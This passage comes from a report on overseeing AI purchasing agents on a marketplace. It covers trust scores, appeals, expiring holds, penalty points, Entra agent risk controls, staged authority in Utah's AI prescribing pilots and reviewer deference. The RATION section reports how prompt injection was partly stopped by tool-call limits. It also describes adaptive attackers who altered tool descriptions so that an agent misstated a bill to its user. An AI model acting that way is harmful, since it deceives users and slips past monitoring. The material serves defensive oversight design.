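The firm can answer most of the questions in the middle column with documents. An email from the marketplace approving the order would end the case. Attribution is harder, because the firm may not know how a thief got in, but login records can help. The marketplace has to establish the breach, so the firm can also win by showing that the evidence is weak.

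Mistaken inputs to a score are about as easy to challenge, if the operator can see them. In AGENTCAP, two anomalies in a row lower an agent's trust score from 0.8 to 0.392, and the agent loses write access. If the operator shows that one of the anomalies was a duplicate log entry, the score returns to 0.56 and the agent regains write access.

Appeals against the weights need different treatment, because changing a weight affects every agent on the platform. If AGENTCAP deducted 10% for each anomaly instead of 30%, two anomalies would leave the agent at about 0.65, with its write access intact. The operator may have good reasons to think 10% is fairer, but someone reviewing one appeal shouldn't make that choice alone. Changing a weight is closer to writing a rule, so the marketplace would do better to consult its operators about the weights before it starts using them and whenever it changes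 them.

The prediction is the hardest part to contest. Suppose a score accurately gives agents with a certain record a 17% chance of being harmful. The operators of the other 83% can truthfully say that their agents are harmless, but that doesn't prove the score wrong. They also can't show that their agents would have behaved well, because the restriction denies the agents the chance to do so.

An operator in this position needs to present evidence that the score didn't include. The small firm could show that it collects quotes at the same time every year, or name suppliers who had asked for its messages. But if the reviewer can only correct the inputs and must accept the resulting score, the firm could prove that its agent was harmless and still not get its access back.

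## How can scores and verified violations be combined?

To avoid locking out firms that can prove their agents harmless, a platform can restrict an agent based on its risk score, then use a finding on whether it committed a violation to decide if the restriction continues. There are several other ways to combine scores and findings, all of which can fail.

### Scores that only direct investigations

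The most cautious option is to use the score to choose which agents to investigate, then penalise only those whose violations a reviewer confirms. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents, this approach restricted about 10 harmless agents instead of 495.

However, the flagged agents stay active while they wait for review. Two reviewers who each spend half an hour on a case can handle 32 cases in an eight-hour day, so 585 flags that arrived together would take them 18 working days. A hijacked agent near the end of the queue could send fake invoices for more than three weeks.

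Investigations can also distort the score. Suppose 5% of florists' agents and 5% of stationers' agents break a rule, but reviewers examine 200 florists' agents and only 20 stationers' agents. They find ten violations among the florists and one among the stationers. If the designers feed these counts back into the score, florists look ten times as dangerous and attract more reviews. It would help to use the share of reviewed agents that broke a rule instead, especially if the marketplace also reviews a random sample, as suggested earlier.

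### Holds that lapse without a finding

To limit harm during an investigation, a platform can use the score to trigger a short hold that ends automatically unless a reviewer confirms a violation. Based on the earlier figures for a two-hour hold, holding all 585 flagged agents would cost the 495 harmless firms $24,750 and save suppliers $85,500.

Microsoft Entra already has some of the parts. After investigating a flagged agent, an administrator has four options, according to Microsoft:

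| Option | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm compromise | Someone has taken over the agent | The risk rating becomes high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents |
| Confirm safe | The flag was a mistake | The rating drops to none, and Entra tries not to flag similar activity |
| Dismiss risk | The activity was real but harmless, or the danger has passed | Entra treats the risk as no longer relevant but keeps flagging similar activity |
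| Disable | The agent must stop at once | The agent can't sign in to Entra or connected apps |

For human sign-ins, Microsoft recommends dismissing the risk after a known penetration test, in which security staff simulate an attack. The small firm's 900 messages are a similar case, because they were unusual even if the agent was only collecting quotes. An administrator who marked them as safe instead might make Entra less likely to flag a hijacker who later sent a similar burst.

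Microsoft says that, for human users, Entra clears a low risk rating after six months if it hasn't risen, but keeps a medium or high one until a policy resolves it or an administrator dismisses it. If agents' ratings work the same way, an agent could stay blocked just because nobody had looked at its case. People can often clear a flag themselves by entering a code from their phone. According to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, agents can't do this, so access policies can only allow or block them. Microsoft's newer controls add options in between, such as read-only access.

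A marketplace that wants holds to expire also has to stop its software from renewing them. The 900 messages will still be in the log when a two-hour hold ends, so the software could immediately impose another, and twelve in a row would suspend the agent for a day without any review. A new hold should require new activity, and the marketplace should cap the total hours on hold per month. But a hijacker can still wait for the hold to end, so it protects suppliers only if someone reviews the case before then.

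### Penalty points

Verified violations can add up to a kind of score. In many countries, each traffic offence adds points to a driver's record, and drivers who reach a limit lose their licence. Johnson's ladder of sanctions for AI agents works similarly. Nobody has tested it, but researchers have studied licence points for decades.

*Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) combined 70 estimates from 26 studies in 11 countries. It found that introducing a points system reduced accidents, deaths and injuries by 15% to 20%, and reduced traffic violations and dangerous driving by around 30%. The effect lasted only about 16 months on average. In the Czech Republic, deaths were about 30% lower, but only for the first three months.

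Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño link the decline to weak enforcement. In the United Arab Emirates, where monitoring was poor, points made no significant difference to speeding, as expected from the earlier condition for deterrence.

The true effect may be smaller, because studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Formal tests found no sign of this bias, but plots of the results looked lopsided. A newer meta-analysis, *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025), estimates reductions of 10% in deaths and 9% in non-fatal injuries. The studies it reviews differ on how long the benefit lasts. In one from Spain, the reduction in deaths persisted throughout the study, but in one from Ireland, an initial drop in crashes did not last.

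Points can also improve predictions. In an Australian study that Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño cite, adding drivers' past offences to a statistical model made it better at identifying who would crash later. A marketplace could likewise use an agent's points in its risk score, with the advantage that each violation has already been verified.

Some drivers evade points by paying another person to claim responsibility for an offence where the driver is hard to identify, such as speeding. Others drive without a valid licence. Operators could similarly pay a dormant company to accept the blame, or let a banned agent log in with an employee's password. The marketplace can prevent operators from shifting blame by recording who is responsible for each agent before it starts work.

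A points system also needs to count software violations differently from driving offences. A driver's ten offences usually involve ten decisions, but one faulty update could make a company's 200 agents break the same rule on the same morning. At one point per agent, that single fault would put the company past a 12-point ban limit. It makes more sense to count the fault once, then add points if the company doesn't fix it after receiving notice.

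### Fixed prohibitions beside adjustable limits

Points are added only after a breach, but software can prevent some breaches. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each tool call an agent proposes. Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as who may receive an email or a maximum of $200 per transfer. It also lists tools that similar tasks have needed. The software blocks any call that breaks these limits or uses an unlisted tool.

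Other limits are adjustable. RATION counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the agent processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile from past harmless runs, so roughly one harmless run in 20 will exceed it. If a call would cross a threshold, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to check whether the user's request requires it, and raises the threshold by half. The agent can then propose the call again. RATION doesn't merge the counts into one score, so a low count can't offset a high one.

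Suppose the purchasing agent's threshold is 40 messages and it tries to send 900 in one task. RATION would pause it eight times but let it continue after each pause. Asking the agent to reconsider may work if a hidden instruction has distracted it from the user's request, which is the main threat Du and colleagues studied. It won't stop a fraudster's agent that is doing what its operator wants. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead of the agent when a user is available.

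On DTap, a benchmark that covers 14 kinds of work, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents under attack also completed 69.1% of users' tasks, up from 65.7%. On three other benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, on a benchmark called AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Users' tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom |
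|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% |
| Also a list of allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% |
| Also adjustable thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from the fixed prohibitions. The adjustable thresholds stopped some further attacks on AgentDyn, but agents also completed fewer tasks there. On the telecom tasks, the thresholds stopped no further attacks. A marketplace with limited time should therefore probably start with clear prohibitions, such as a hard spending cap at checkout.

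Attackers who knew how RATION worked used repeated attempts to raise their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. They altered the tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. It had made no forbidden call, so there was nothing to block. When Du and colleagues protected the descriptions, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

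*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also combines fixed permissions with limits that tighten. An agent that delegates work can't pass on more authority or a larger budget than it has. In the paper's evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated its policies, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

### Authority that grows in stages

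A platform can also start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

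The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and says the state does not endorse the product. It also largely preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies if the AI physically harms them.

A clean record over 100 patients is fairly weak evidence that a system is safe. A system that makes a mistake with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100. A system with an error rate of 0.6% would have about the same chance of a clean record after 500 patients. That level of assurance may be enough for prescribing acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill.

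An earlier pilot in Utah also raises the question of who should judge the evidence. In that pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months. But these were Doctronic's own physicians, and they may sometimes have deferred to the AI. The state has since begun an independent review.

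A platform must also be able to reduce an agent's authority. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. A platform should decide in advance who can move an agent back a stage and on what evidence.

For the purchasing agent, someone at the firm could confirm the first 100 orders, and the marketplace could review the next 400 after the agent places them. But a fraudster could place 500 honest orders for $20 each before attempting a large theft, so the marketplace should count small and large orders separately. It should also return an agent to an earlier stage after a major change to its model.

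### The enforcement pyramid

Under staged authority, an agent is given more authority as it proves reliable. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) discusses when regulators should become stricter. Persuasion is at the wide base of their enforcement pyramid because regulators should use it most often. Above it come warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent licence revocation.

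The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the firm doesn't cooperate, and moves down again once it does. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better when firms know the regulator can eventually impose severe sanctions. The marketplace might first ask the small firm to install a spending cap, then lower the firm's limit to $1,000 if it refuses, and suspend the firm only if it keeps exceeding that limit.

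Critics, including Robert Baldwin and Julia Black in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), often object that escalating step by step can be too slow when the danger is very serious. The approach also assumes that the regulator deals with the same firm often enough for each to respond to the other. AI agents make both problems worse, because a hijacked agent can do its damage in an hour and a dishonest operator can return under a new name.

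The marketplace can solve the first problem by separating containment from punishment. It can restrict a dangerous agent to read-only access immediately, then move up the pyramid slowly when deciding whether to penalise the firm.

### The purchasing agent under a combined design

Suppose the marketplace adopts this separation. On Tuesday, the purchasing agent places the $6,200 order, and on Thursday it sends the 900 messages. The case could then proceed like this:

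| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:00 | Signal: the agent has sent 900 messages in an hour | Scoring software |
| 10:01 | Hold: the agent may send five messages an hour, and the owner must confirm payments to new suppliers; the hold lapses at 14:00 | Software, under published limits |
| 10:05 | Notice: the owner learns what triggered the hold, when it ends and how to reply | Automatic |
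| 11:00 | Evidence: a reviewer reads the saved logs and phones the owner | First reviewer |
| 12:30 | Finding on the messages: no violation, so the hold ends | First reviewer |
| Friday, 12:00 | Notice about the $6,200 order: the firm has three working days to reply | First reviewer |
| Next Thursday, 12:00 | Finding on the order and penalty | Second reviewer |
| Up to 14 days later | Appeal: the firm may appeal and receives a decision within five working days | Appeals officer new to the case |
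| 90 days after the finding | Expiry: the penalty point disappears | Automatic |

The hold still lets the agent buy from its usual suppliers, so a mistaken hold harms the firm less than a full suspension would. The marketplace sends the notice to a phone number from the firm's registration, because a hijacker might control the agent's email account.

The owner explains by phone that the agent was collecting quotes for the busy season, and two suppliers confirm this. The reviewer dismisses the flag, which then no longer lowers the agent's trust score, but the software will still detect the next burst.

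While reading the logs, the reviewer also finds Tuesday's order. The owner thought the marketplace had approved it but can't find any message confirming this. The second reviewer decides that the agent more likely than not exceeded its limit without permission, which is enough for a mild penalty, though a ban would need much stronger evidence. The firm receives a warning, one penalty point and seven days to install a hard cap. If it misses that deadline, its spending limit drops to $1,000 until the cap passes a test.

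The warning can stand during an appeal because it doesn't take away any access. If the penalty were a 15-day suspension, the appeals officer would need to decide within the first few days, for the same reasons that prompt hearings mattered in *Barry v. Barchi*. The officer can also correct the score's inputs and order a search for other firms affected by the same mistake.

If the reviewer instead found that someone in another country had logged in and sent fake invoices, there would be reasonable grounds to suspect a hijacking. The reviewer could then extend the hold once, to 48 hours in total, and limit the agent to read-only access. The hold would end early if the firm reset its credentials and the reviewer confirmed that the intruder was locked out. If the danger remained after 48 hours, a second reviewer would have to approve any longer restriction in writing. The firm would receive a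 penalty point only if it had broken a security requirement, such as by publishing its password.

### When reviewers fall behind or defer to the score

This design works only if someone looks at each case within four hours. If the 585 flags were spread evenly over a month's 21 working days, reviewers would face about 28 a day. Two reviewers could just keep up, but they would have little time for cases like Tuesday's order, and holds outside office hours would require another shift. If a faulty update triggered 300 flags in one morning, the reviewers would fall far behind.

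The marketplace therefore has to decide in advance what happens to unreviewed holds. If they all continue, honest firms suffer because the marketplace has too few staff. If they all lapse, an attacker can set off hundreds of flags from cheap accounts and wait for the holds to lapse at 14:00.

A reasonable compromise is to let most holds lapse, extend those on payments to new bank accounts by a day, and compensate firms whose agents turn out to be harmless. The earlier figure of $50 for a two-hour hold implies $25 an hour, so compensating 30 such firms for the extra day would cost the marketplace $18,000. That gives it a good reason to hire more reviewers. Reviewers should start with the cases that could cause the largest losses, and group agents that seem to share a fault.

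A reviewer with a long queue may start to confirm whatever the software flags. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the 585 flags regardless of the evidence, the marketplace would restrict about 470 harmless agents. Its managers would see 95% agreement and might conclude that the score was highly accurate. Retraining the score on those confirmations would then build the mistakes into it. In Entra, an administrator's confirmation of a compromise directly raises the agent's risk rating, so a careless confirmation takes effect immediately.

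Reviewers should therefore write down which requirement the agent broke, and which log entry proves it, before they see the score. They would still know that the software had flagged the case, which could bias them. To remove that clue, the marketplace could mix in randomly chosen agents that the software hadn't flagged, without telling the reviewers which they were. If one case in five was random, a day with 28 flags would include seven extra cases and take three and a half more hours of work. Reviewers who kept confirming violations in most of the random cases would almost certainly be doing so without checking them. If reviewers found a real violation in a random case, the marketplace would learn about a kind of misconduct that its score had missed.
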